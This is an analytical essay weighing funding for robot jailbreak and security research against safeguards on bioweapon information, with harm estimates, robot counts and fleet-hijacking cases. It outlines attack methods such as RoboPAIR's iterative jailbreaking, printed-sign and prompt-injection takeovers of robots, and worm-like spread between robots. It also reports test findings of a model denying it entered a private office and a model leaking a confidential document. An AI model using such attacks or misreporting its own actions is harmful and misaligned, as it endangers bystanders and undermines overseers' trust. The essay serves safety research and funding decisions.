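One reason for this extra weight is that an epidemic can overwhelm hospitals, so that people with treatable illnesses die as well, and can damage an economy for years. But if an analyst includes those losses in the harm per success, applying the extra weight too would count them twice. The remaining reason is the moral view that concentrated loss is worse than scattered loss. People who lose a relative to a single robot have good reason to reject that view, because their loss is no smaller when nobody else dies that day.

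Risk analysts also worry that officials give too much weight to extremes. *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Schneier, 2011) reproduces a summary of Mueller and Stewart's book on US homeland security spending, which rose by more than $1 trillion in the decade after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Mueller and Stewart found that officials focused on worst cases and neglected how unlikely they were, exaggerated what terrorists could do, and added probabilities that they should have multiplied. The last error is especially serious for a biological weapon, because an attempt that must succeed at six stages, each with a 50% chance, has an overall chance of only about 1.6%.

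Philosophers have asked whether even plain expected harm gives extreme outcomes too much weight. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working, then for one worth 100 years at slightly lower odds, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the chance is less than one in 10²¹, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

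Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to weigh probabilities against payoffs has one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory gives up a sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A timid theory at some point refuses a tiny extra risk, however large the prize. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

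The same problem arises with harms. A reckless funder would let robots keep killing a hundred people a year to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently large disaster. Given a choice between preventing two disasters, a timid funder would prevent the slightly more likely one even if the other were vastly larger. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even harder to defend for harms than for benefits, since extra suffering doesn't seem to matter less as the total grows.

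The paradox matters less to this choice because the forecast chance of an epidemic isn't tiny. A yearly risk of 1.25% adds up to about 12% over ten years, and a yearly risk of 0.4% adds up to about 4%. Someone who rejects the devil's later offers can still care about that difference of eight percentage points.

Small probabilities also arise when one person considers what their own work would achieve. If 1,000 people share the credit for reducing the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, each accounts for a reduction of about 1 in 118,000. Some philosophers propose treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, but if all 1,000 people did so and quit, nobody would prevent the 850 expected deaths. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is difficult to find a principle that dismisses work for the long-term future without also dismissing seatbelts, voting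 and safer nuclear reactors. Kokotajlo adds that it would be naive to prioritize preventing extinction over everything else if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

Giving extra weight to extremes would also change priorities within robot safety. Raising deaths to the power of 1.2 makes a fleet takeover that kills 10,000 people count as about 63,000 deaths, which raises the example fleet's expected harm from 100 to about 630 a year. Separate attacks on the same robots still count as 0.1. A funder who favors biology because epidemics are so large should, for the same reason, spend robot money on shared servers and software updates before individual household robots.

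## How do researchers and funders justify their priorities?

People who want more work on robot safety argue that robots will soon be common, that almost nobody is preparing for it, and that a little money would achieve a lot. They rarely cite expected deaths. People who put weapons information first argue mainly that the worst case would be so severe. Both sides can be right, since a smaller problem that nobody works on may still deserve the next grant. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether robot safety is neglected, whether manufacturers will pay for it anyway, and whether chatbot safeguards already protect robots.

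### The arguments for working on robots

Perlo and colleagues address lawmakers more than funders. They divide the risks of AI that acts through a body into physical, informational, economic and social ones, and jailbreaks are just one example of a physical risk. Other risks range from home robots that record their owners to mass unemployment. They compare rules in the US, the UK and the European Union and find that physical harm is among the better-covered risks, but mostly for cars, drones and factory machines. No established process certifies a robot that might move between homes, shops and schools.

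Perlo and colleagues want governments to fund safety research, require certification before robots go into use, and settle who is liable for injuries. Some of the work is reconciling existing laws. For example, one EU law requires makers to keep records of a machine's safety decisions for a year, while another requires at least six months. Perlo and colleagues argue for action on robots, but they don't argue for taking money from other work. They also don't estimate how many injuries their proposals would prevent or how much the proposals would cost.

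Häon and Stocking (2026), in *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, address donors more directly. Their essay launched the Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit with a seed grant from the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact. They argue that the problem is important because an AI system trying to cause physical harm must currently persuade a person to act for it, and a capable robot would remove that obstacle. They call it neglected because companies have raised over $18.7 billion to build robot models and humanoids, while dedicated safety funding, as far as they know, "rounds to zero". They also call it tractable, meaning that useful projects are easy to find because researchers can adapt methods from chatbots and older robotics, though they don't claim that anyone will solve the whole problem soon.

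Häon and Stocking worry about robots that pass their tests and later cause harm that nobody tested for. Jailbreaks fit this description well, because a vulnerable robot can work perfectly until someone attacks it. Ordinary clumsiness is not their concern. Robot models typically fail at 10% to 20% of tasks in controlled tests, but Häon and Stocking expect developers to fix such frequent failures because nobody would buy the robots otherwise.

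The Institute plans to train people rather than run its own experiments. It will offer 12-week fellowships with access to real robots, two workshops a year and, from 2027, a free online course. Häon and Stocking reason that five in-house researchers would probably have done good work elsewhere, whereas a fellowship could train thirty people a year. A donor would be paying for researchers who might make robots safer in a few years, so the value of the grant depends on how many stay in the field.

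Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson agree with most of this. In 2026 they launched Convergent Robotics, a research lab that will attack robot models on real hardware to find their weaknesses. They put more emphasis on harms beyond immediate injury, such as robots that remove their own safety devices or build copies of themselves. They also fear that robots could make coups easier. A would-be dictator now needs thousands of soldiers to obey, but a few people at the top might be able to seize power with enough armed robots.

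Jailbreak defenses wouldn't prevent that coup, because the robots would be obeying their owner. A robot that ignored everyone else's instructions might even serve a dictator better. The argument supports a broad robot safety program that includes jailbreak research. Alt and colleagues also mention terrorists abusing civilian drones, which is closer to the attacks that jailbreak researchers study.

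Other advocates concede that a single robot failure does limited, local harm, but they worry that robots running the same model can all fail in the same way at the same time. They think this kind of risk is neglected because it is too small for funders who focus on global catastrophes and too dependent on advanced AI for people who handle ordinary accidents.

This argument fits the evidence best, since it doesn't require one robot to cause a disaster. However, sharing a model does not in itself raise the average number of failures. If each of 1,000 robots has a 1% chance of failing, the expected number is

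1,000 × 0.01 = 10,

whether they fail separately or together. Separate failures would almost never exceed 30, but a completely shared flaw would give a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail at once. The argument should therefore appeal most to funders who give catastrophes extra weight, and they are the people most likely to favor biology. A shared flaw could also raise the average by attracting attackers, who would have to find it only once. They would still need a way to reach every robot, since a printed sign affects only the robots that see it.

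### The case for weapons information first

AI companies defend their focus on weapons by citing harm that is enormous and hard to reverse. They can add that a dangerous answer, such as a laboratory protocol, can't be taken back once an attacker has read it. The company that hosts the model has its best chance to intervene before it sends the answer.

A funder who specializes in biosecurity can justify prioritizing safeguards on dangerous information with forecasts such as GovAI's 12,000 extra deaths a year, whereas nobody has a comparable estimate for robots. Testing chatbots is also cheaper than testing robots, because it requires only a computer and people who know the subject.

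The weakness of this argument is that it considers the size of the whole problem, not how much harm more spending would prevent now that companies have built their classifiers. Companies also have their own reasons to continue. Their published policies promise protection against weapons, and a company that broke that promise would face a scandal even if its last million dollars of classifier work had prevented very little harm.

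The two causes sometimes share supporters. Jared Perlo thanks GovAI, the organization behind the bioterrorism estimate, for supporting the paper on robot policy.

### Two other claims on the same money

Some people would give the next grant to neither cause, because they think the greatest danger is misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Capable misaligned AI could do enormous damage even without robots. Developers who prevent misalignment could ask trustworthy AI systems to work out how to make robots safe.

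Häon and Stocking reply that robots with good manual skills may arrive before AI can advance robotics research by itself. Alt and colleagues expect AI to learn many physical skills gradually, while people choose what kinds of robots they want. They don't see robotics as a single problem that a superintelligent system will one day solve.

Evidence from 2026 gives the misalignment argument some support. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) lists recent successes by general-purpose models not built specifically for robots. Claude planned a rover's route on Mars, and OpenAI's Astra beat the best specialized robot models at handling objects. If the same model writes software and moves a robot's arms, research that makes it more trustworthy should help in both roles. That research wouldn't necessarily stop a jailbreak, though. A jailbroken robot does harm because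 a person asked it to, so even a model with no bad goals of its own needs to recognize when to refuse.

These results also bear on the case for Convergent Robotics. Alt and colleagues suspect that AI learns some abilities best by acting in the physical world. They say they would see less need for separate safety methods inside the model if strong physical skills could emerge from text alone. Astra's success is a step toward that condition but doesn't meet it, because such models also learn from images. Even if the condition were met, they would want better ways to monitor robots and specify safe behavior.

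Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a different case for funding in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, calling societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Resilience could mean faster vaccine production and DNA synthesis screening for epidemics, and an off switch that bystanders can reach and an office that collects reports of attacks for robots.

Resilience measures such as vaccine production work whichever model the attacker used, so the case for spending money on them rather than on classifiers gets stronger as open-weight models improve. An AI company can't easily reassign its red team to vaccine production, so the choice is more realistic for governments and for philanthropists who fund several kinds of work.

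Kapoor et al. and the Physical AI Safety Institute each describe their own cause as exceptionally neglected. A funder can't compare these claims without knowing how much people already spend on each cause.

### How neglected robot safety is

The $18.7 billion figure is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. About $7.9 billion went to companies that concentrate on robot models and $10.8 billion to makers of humanoids, which have to pay for hardware as well as AI. The total includes $1.23 billion for World Labs, whose models have several uses besides robotics. It also covers everything these companies have raised over their lifetimes, rather than a yearly budget.

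More importantly, this money is for building robots, so it is better evidence of the problem's scale than of its neglect. Investors who put in that much presumably expect to sell many robots.

The claim that safety funding rounds to zero depends on counting only "dedicated" funding. The best-known robot jailbreak study drew on general grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and an Army research alliance. GovAI and a French center for AI safety supported Perlo. Bhamidipaty and Robson worked in Anthropic's fellowship program. Google DeepMind released an open-source test of jailbreak resistance, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, in November, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). So several organizations pay for this research, usually as part of larger programs.

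If each of the roughly 120 attack and defense studies that Liu and colleagues counted cost $100,000 (an invented figure), the total would be about $12 million, less than a thousandth of what investors have put into the robots.

Public money for robotics goes largely to making robots more capable. ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, has budgeted £88.5 million for its Robot Dexterity program, according to the program's *Funding* page. The program aims to transform what robots can do and raise productivity. ARIA is also funding work on robot locomotion, and in the US, NSF has invited proposals from teams working on AI for physical systems. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, has £27 million, less than a third of the Robot Dexterity budget.

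*UT To Lead NSF Center That Will Study How Robots and People* (Yarbrough, 2026) describes a project closer to safety. Six universities and their industry partners will spend five years placing assistive robots in everyday settings and studying how people and robots learn to live together. The project is separate from jailbreak research, but it could show how people treat robots in practice, including how they misuse them, which laboratory attacks can't show.

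Agencies that fund better robots could also fund work on making them harder to misuse. One percent of the dexterity budget would be £885,000, enough to employ several researchers for a year without taking money from biosecurity. ARIA already has an interest in the subject because it supports research on AI systems with quantitative proofs of safety, and Perlo and colleagues suggest that governments could require such proofs for robots.

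The claim that robot jailbreak research is neglected is exaggerated but basically right. There is little research, it is scattered, and few funders seem to treat it as a separate field. But it is less neglected than it was a year ago, now that both Google DeepMind and Anthropic are testing how general-purpose models behave in robots.

### Whether manufacturers will pay anyway

Manufacturers have a reason to prevent accidents because customers would notice a robot's mistakes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. Safety has also become a selling point. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents Google DeepMind's latest robot model as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

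Perlo and colleagues take seriously the commercial argument for safe robots, which they compare to Apple's success in selling privacy, but they expect that the rush to ship products may push companies away from safety. As a warning, Alt and colleagues point to British factory owners of the 1830s, who kept using their machines even though many workers lost fingers and hands.

Jailbreak resistance is harder to sell than reliability because buyers notice when a robot drops a plate but can't see that a stranger with a printed sign could take it over. Public tests such as ASIMOV-Jailbreak could help by giving buyers a number to compare, if someone other than the manufacturer runs them.

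The threat of a lawsuit also gives manufacturers a stronger reason to prevent accidents than attacks. Someone injured by a robot's mistake can sue the manufacturer, but after a jailbreak the manufacturer can blame the attacker. The victim might answer that the company should have foreseen the attack because researchers had already published it. If courts agree, publishing an attack would give manufacturers a financial reason to fix the flaw, making attack studies more valuable than their technical findings alone suggest.

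Who would pay is still unclear. Perlo and colleagues ask whether to blame the person who gave the last instruction, the software developer or the original manufacturer. Germany and the UK have partly answered this for cars. In Germany, a person who must be ready to take over from the car still counts as its driver. In more automated cars, the "keeper", who is much like an owner, is strictly liable. A 2024 British law makes an authorized company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while the car drives itself.

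If the German rule were applied to household robots, a family could have to pay for damage from an attack on a model it cannot repair. The British rule would make a company that can repair the model pay, so it would do more to encourage jailbreak defenses. Perlo and colleagues warn that strict liability could also discourage companies from selling useful robots. Insurers could spread the cost, but they would have to guess what to charge because there is no record of real attacks.

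Lawsuits do even less to prevent epidemics. Investigators might never trace an outbreak to a chatbot's answer. Even if they did, 100,000 deaths at GovAI's rate of about $8.3 million each would come to $830 billion, more than almost any company could pay. Once a company is bankrupt, further deaths cost it nothing, so liability can't make it spend as much on prevention as the harm would justify. This is a good reason for governments and philanthropists to put more of their money into biological safeguards and let manufacturers pay for more of the work on robot safety.

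Abuse at home is an exception because the attacker may be the customer. A manufacturer doesn't lose a sale when a buyer uses the robot to watch or threaten a partner, and lawsuits are unlikely to replace that financial pressure when the abuse stays hidden.

### Whether chatbot safeguards protect robots

There would be little need for separate research on robots if chatbot safeguards worked equally well in them. Perlo and colleagues accept that the risks from chatbots and robots overlap considerably. But they argue that a safer language model, though helpful, wouldn't prevent everything that can go wrong when the model controls a robot used for a particular task, such as assisting in surgery.

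Häon and Stocking go further and say that safeguards built for chatbots probably won't hold up in robots. Their example is *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), which connected language models to a small wheeled robot and asked it to deliver butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people steering the robot through similar controls. The team then tried to make the robot misbehave by letting its battery run low, leading the model to believe the charger was broken, and offering a repair in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on an unattended laptop.

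Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen but told the person exactly where to find the laptop. Häon and Stocking conclude that Claude's restriction on revealing a user's secrets is shallow, because the same model would refuse to reveal them in text.

The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Sharrock and colleagues say that Claude may not have understood that the document was confidential, and in its message Claude described the screen as showing what looked like an email inbox. They also didn't report testing whether Claude would refuse if given the same document as text. If Claude misread the picture, it needed better vision, and training it to refuse more firmly would not have helped.

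In December 2026, Bhamidipaty and colleagues made a comparison that Butter-Bench lacks by testing five of Anthropic's current Claude models in six everyday situations, first in written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the hypotheticals, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings and did much worse. The small Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

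The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't predict how often a household robot would do these things. They also didn't jailbreak the models. But the experiment is good evidence that how a model behaves in text can be a poor guide to how it behaves when controlling a robot.

Tests on real robot arms support the same conclusion. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark that the group Robocurve published in September. Three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2, received orders to perform five hazardous tasks. The models gave 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task.

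These results seem to contradict those of Yeke and colleagues, whose general-purpose models refused at least 94% of openly harmful instructions. The difference in method may partly explain this. Yeke and colleagues asked the models whether to go ahead, whereas RoboHarm put models in control and observed what they did. Being asked for a judgment may prompt a model to think about safety. BadRobot's mismatch attack exploits a similar gap between a model's words and its commands. The 22 refusals also don't measure how often the arms completed a dangerous task, since a robot can fail without refusing.

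Google DeepMind's results are more encouraging. EconoTimes reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of jailbreaks on ASIMOV-Jailbreak. Argon is a general-purpose model, so a developer that deliberately tests for attacks on robots may be able to protect one without building a separate model. The figure comes from the company's own benchmark, and RoboGuard lost much of its strength in other people's tests. Even at 99.5%, someone who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success:

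1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

An automated attack on a chatbot can easily make 200 attempts, but a person holding up signs to a robot in a shop would probably attract attention before making that many.

Häon and Stocking's argument based on how robots are designed now looks weaker. They wrote in mid-2026 that developers don't use language models to control robots directly, because the results are poor, and that specialized robot models differ too much for chatbot safeguards to fit. RoboHarm's use of Astra and Fable shows that the first point is out of date. Where general-purpose models replace specialized ones, chatbot developers become directly responsible for how robots behave, and their existing safety staff have more to contribute.

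The argument about where the model runs is stronger. A moving robot can't wait for a slow connection, so manufacturers have good reason to put the model on the robot, as self-driving car companies do. Limited space and power also favor smaller models. Sharrock and colleagues note that the planner in Figure's Helix humanoid system had seven billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots have. A hosted classifier can't check a robot that is offline, and an attacker with access to the model's files can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

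Keeping every robot online would solve part of this problem, but Alt and colleagues point out that permanent connections to a fleet bring security and privacy risks. Running the model on each robot makes it harder for the developer to stop a single attack, but also harder for an attacker to control the whole fleet through a server. For a funder mostly concerned about attacks on whole fleets, a robot that works offline and accepts only carefully verified updates may be the safer design.

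These safeguards are also limited against a robot's owner, who doesn't need a jailbreak if they can download an unrestricted model. Robot jailbreak defenses are most useful when the attacker is someone else, such as a stranger, a hacker or a household member without the skill to replace the software.

### What robot research gives back

So far, jailbreak methods have moved mainly from chatbots to robots. Robey and colleagues built RoboPAIR on PAIR, in which one language model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a third model scores the answer from one to ten. The first model uses the score to improve its next prompt. RoboPAIR's main addition was a check that the robot could execute the result.

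That addition is also relevant to software agents, AI systems that send emails, edit files or make purchases by calling functions, much as a robot's planner does. An attack on an agent matters when the agent takes a harmful action, regardless of what the agent says it did. Robot researchers have had to measure actions from the start, and their experience could help people who test agents. For example, Fable 5.1's false denials about the private office are relevant to a company that lets an agent work on its accounts, because the company needs to know whether the agent will report opening the wrong file.

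Attacks through a robot's camera also resemble attacks on software agents. A sign that redirects a robot dog works like hidden text on a web page that redirects a software agent, and a defense that teaches models to distinguish their user's instructions from other words they see could protect both. Alt and colleagues add that monitoring for robots will have to become much more efficient, because a robot can't pause for long while something checks its next movement. More efficient monitoring would also be useful in software.

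Safeguards on weapons information would gain less from robot jailbreak research, apart from any general progress against jailbreaks. For example, a check on what a robot is carrying won't help a biology classifier detect dangerous information in a conversation.

A funder can count these benefits in favor of robot research, but should also consider what it would cost to get them directly. Häon and Stocking acknowledge that the work usually needs robots, simulators and a lot of computing, and that few university groups have all three. A team that wants to protect software agents can test them without buying a robot. The main reason to fund robot jailbreak research is therefore still to protect people from robots.

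## How many robots, with what skills, would make their misuse the larger concern?

Robots would have to become far more numerous, or far easier to seize in bulk, before their misuse matched the harm forecast from biological weapons. The danger could also grow if robots learn to handle unfamiliar tasks, or if people can download good robot models and strip out the safeguards. Only some of these changes would make jailbreak research more valuable. More robots with better skills would make jailbreaks more harmful. But controlling many robots from one system mostly helps hackers, and an attacker with a downloaded model may not need a jailbreak.

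### How many robots there are

For attacks on one robot at a time, the break-even figure was 850 million robots. It falls to 8.5 million if the biological forecast is 100 times too high, or if robot work gets a hundredth of the money. Both figures assume that one successful attack in ten kills someone. A robot should therefore count towards either figure only if it is strong enough to kill and takes open-ended orders that an attacker could abuse.

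Humanoids come closest to that description, but there are few of them. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to data from the research firm IDC reported in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives other counts for the same six months, from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes the head of a Chinese industry body as putting China's shipments above 40,000, or 97% of the world total.

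The organizations counting humanoids probably define them differently. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts only machines taller than 140 cm as full-size, and its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts sales of those at about 7,000 in all of 2025. Estimates differ even for the market leader, AgiBot. IDC credits it with just over 8,600 shipments in the half-year. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company claims 9,700, citing another research firm.

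The disagreement between the counts doesn't matter much here. Even if the highest count, about 41,000 worldwide, is right and twice as many humanoids ship in the second half of the year, the total for 2026 would be about 124,000, so there are probably fewer than 150,000 in use. That number would have to grow 57-fold to reach 8.5 million, which would take about six years if it doubled every year. It would take less than two and a half years if the number grew as fast as IDC says shipments did, but few industries keep up such a pace for long. Reaching 850 million would take more than 12 years of annual doubling.

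Many of these humanoids also can't do much on their own. The federation says most current uses are specialized and often need a person to control the robot remotely.

The number of household robots passed 8.5 million long ago. Companies sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025. Robot vacuums and similar machines are too weak to kill anyone under ordinary circumstances, but they can spy on people. At the illustrative rate used earlier, in which spying adds the equivalent of one death a year per million robots, the robots sold in 2025 would add the equivalent of about 34 deaths a year. That is a serious harm, but a small fraction of the 850 deaths on the biological side.

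Robotaxis are the opposite case, because each one can kill but there are only a few thousand. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo, the leading American operator, had about 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a stock exchange filing by the Chinese operator Pony AI, reports 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. A third operator, WeRide, had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026).

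Together, these fleets have about 8,600 cars. The total would reach 13,300 by the end of December if Pony AI met its target and Waymo met its goal of 8,000 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Neither total includes Baidu's Apollo Go, which operates in 30 cities. These fleets are small, but they come into contact with many people. Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day, according to regulators' data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

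| Machines | Latest count | Could one kill a bystander? | Does it take open-ended orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 19,100 to about 41,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 | Possibly, if it is heavy | Some do |
| Consumer robots | 34.2 million sold in 2025 | Very unlikely | Few do |
| Transport and logistics robots, including delivery | 117,500 sold in 2025 | Yes, if it is heavy | Few do |
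| Robotaxis (Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide) | About 8,600 in use | Yes | No, the passenger chooses a destination |
| Industrial robots | 5 million in use in 2025 | Yes | Few do |

The last two columns are rough judgments, but no kind of robot yet combines large numbers, dangerous strength and open-ended orders. Industrial robots could change that fastest. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts 5 million of them already in use, so their owners would only have to connect them to a language model. The best number to watch is therefore how many strong robots take orders in ordinary language, which sales figures don't show.

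### How one flaw can reach a whole fleet

Most household robots and many larger ones connect to a server that their manufacturer runs. The server checks who owns each robot and passes on the owner's commands. If it doesn't check properly, one customer may be able to control other customers' robots.

Software engineer Sammy Azdoufal found such a flaw while trying to steer a new DJI robot vacuum with a game controller. Fortune (2026) reports that DJI's servers treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Azdoufal could watch live video from strangers' homes, turn on the microphones and draw up floor plans, but reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

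A larger case that Azdoufal had found came to light in October 2026. It involved Eiliko, a talking toy robot sold by Energize Lab that runs on a language model. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children. With a reporter's cooperation, Azdoufal also changed the memory of one toy, which then told the reporter that their parents had died in a car crash. In a later test, the toy gave sexually explicit, coercive commands.

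Azdoufal said an attacker could alter the whole fleet at once, but demonstrated the attack on only one toy. The physical danger is slight, because the attack affected what the toy said and what data it exposed. A child who trusts the toy could still be seriously harmed by believing it or doing what it says.

Robot vacuums provide the largest numbers. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a researcher who found that one Shark vacuum could send commands to others. The researcher took over a second vacuum they owned, then watched network traffic in one region for 24 hours and saw responses associated with the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers. The researcher didn't try to control those machines, so the figure is only a rough upper limit for that region.

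The Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, is far more dangerous than a vacuum. In August 2026, security researcher Olivier Laflamme showed how to take full control of one from Bluetooth range without a password. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency, rates the flaw as high severity (*CVE-2026-76640*, 2026). A hijacked G1 could pass the attack to another in range, much as in the Bluetooth attack that IEEE RAS described a year earlier. However, Laflamme tested this on only two robots in the same room (Paganini, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, 2026), so nobody knows how far it would spread in a warehouse.

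The G1 weighs about 90 pounds. Laflamme warned that an attacker could turn off its collision detection and that the robot could badly hurt a child it ran into. An attacker could also spy through its cameras or walk it out of the building. But someone who sees it coming can usually get out of the way, and a humanoid can't chase a crowd as a car can. A thousand hijacked G1s could therefore plausibly meet California's definition of a catastrophe, but not OpenAI's.

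The earlier fleet example assumed a 1% yearly chance of a takeover and one death for every ten vehicles seized. Applied to the 8,600 robotaxis, this gives

0.01 × 8,600 × 0.1 = 8.6 deaths a year.

That already matches the biological estimate if the forecast is 100 times too high. Matching the central forecast of 850 deaths would take 850,000 robotaxis. If the number of robotaxis grew fivefold every 14 months, as Waymo plans for its own fleet, it would reach 850,000 in a little over three years. If every 100 humanoids seized caused one death, which seems high for today's machines, the 20,000 humanoids AgiBot had built by September would account for two expected deaths a year.

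This threshold depends on the assumed 1% yearly chance of a fleet takeover, which is a guess. Nobody has publicly shown that they could take over a robotaxi fleet, and a company that carries passengers presumably guards its servers better than a toymaker does. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the threshold rises from 850,000 cars to 8.5 million. Insurance prices don't provide a better estimate of that chance. Pony AI reports that insuring one of its latest cars costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025, but insurers set such prices mainly from records of ordinary crashes, which contain no fleet takeovers.

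### Why most of this lies outside jailbreak research

Of the cases that reached many robots, almost none required anyone to fool a language model.

| Case | Robots within reach | What an attacker could do | Would a jailbreak-resistant model have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI vacuums | Nearly 7,000 | Watch and listen in people's homes | No |
| Shark vacuums | Up to 674,000 in one region | Steer them and, on some models, use the camera | No |
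| Eiliko toys | 68,000 | Read conversations and change what the toy says | Partly, by refusing to say harmful things |
| Unitree G1, Bluetooth flaw | Those in radio range, perhaps spreading further | Walk a 90-pound machine into someone | No |
| Unitree Go2 at Black Hat | Those that see the sign or hear the voice | Make the robot dog behave aggressively | Yes |

The Eiliko case shows how the two problems can overlap. The attacker got in through the server, but the language model still produced the words. Some of its safeguards still worked, since it produced a warning against getting into a stranger's car. A more resistant model might have refused to speak the sexual commands, but it could not have protected the stored conversations.

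Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented two ways to take over Unitree's robots to the German hacker association CCC. The first used prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into what a model reads, to gain full control of a robot's software through its AI agent. The second used a flaw in the company's cloud service and could take over any G1 connected to the internet. A better-trained model might have blocked the first attack, but keeping the model away from the robot's system software would have been a more reliable fix, because it would work even if an attacker fooled the model.

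The research literature doesn't match this pattern. Liu and colleagues found that 15 of 58 attack studies dealt with users' instructions, while only 6 dealt with networks, cloud services and the software that connects a robot's parts. Only 2 of 61 defense studies covered those connected systems. The gap is partly due to the review's method, which deliberately left out most conventional robot security research. But conventional security specialists are behind too. In December, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON launched an open database that lists 255 flaws specific to robots. Only about half have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software, and the group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety.

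Jailbreak researchers could help most with fleets by studying messages between robots. If robots share instructions in ordinary language, one that has been fooled may pass the attacker's orders to the others. Such an attack wouldn't need a flaw in the server, so better passwords wouldn't stop it. Liu and colleagues cite early work on these attacks, including InfectBot, which studies how one compromised robot can spread unsafe actions. But they count only four attack studies and four defense studies on communication between robots.

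For the other routes, secure updates probably prevent more harm. SharkNinja fixed its vacuums by changing its cloud service, which protected every machine without the owners doing anything. Unitree fixed part of the G1 problem the same way, within about two months of Laflamme's report. The rest needed new software on the robots, which Unitree released on September 1, although Laflamme has not checked that it works.

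A fix of that kind protects only the robots that receive it. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) describes how the video maker Benn Jordan exploited a year-old flaw on a Unitree robot dog and found suspicious traffic from the robot to servers in China. Owners who distrust a manufacturer may refuse its updates, however well engineered they are. Attackers can also use the update system to seize a fleet, so each robot should check that an update comes from the manufacturer.

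A fleet shutdown limits the damage after an attacker gets in. Suppose hijacked robots do harm at a steady rate and their owners would otherwise need an hour to disconnect them all. A command that stops every robot after six minutes would prevent 90% of the harm. RoboGuard, by comparison, roughly halved the harm from jailbreaks in tests by other researchers. Companies can also practice a shutdown without knowing which flaw an attacker will use.

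But stopping is not always safe. A robotaxi that halts on a highway endangers its passengers, and a humanoid may drop what it is carrying. An attacker who gains access to the shutdown command could also disable every robot at once, which would be serious in a hospital. The command should therefore use a separate channel from ordinary instructions and bring each type of robot to a safe stop.

For fleet compromise, the most useful indicators are how many heavy robots someone can control through a single account, server or update, and how quickly the operator can stop them. The flaws described here that reached tens of thousands of machines affected toys and vacuums. A comparable flaw in 10,000 vehicles would be a much stronger reason to shift money to robot security, though most of that money should go to people who protect servers.

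### How skilled robots would have to be

A hijacked car needs no new skills to kill someone. Skill matters more for robots with hands, because an attacker may want them to open doors, find a person in an unfamiliar building or use a tool. Such an attack involves several steps, and the robot has to complete each one.

The failure rates of 10% to 20% that *The Case for Physical AI Safety* gives for controlled tests would add up over a whole attack. If a robot succeeds 85% of the time at each step, the chance of completing five steps in a row is

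0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44.

In an unfamiliar building, the robot's success rate per step would probably be lower. If it succeeds at each step 50% of the time, its chance of completing all five is about 3%, compared with 95% if it succeeds 99% of the time. The indicator to watch is therefore how often a robot completes a whole job in a place its developers haven't prepared it for, since a robot can score well on short, familiar tasks and poorly on longer jobs.

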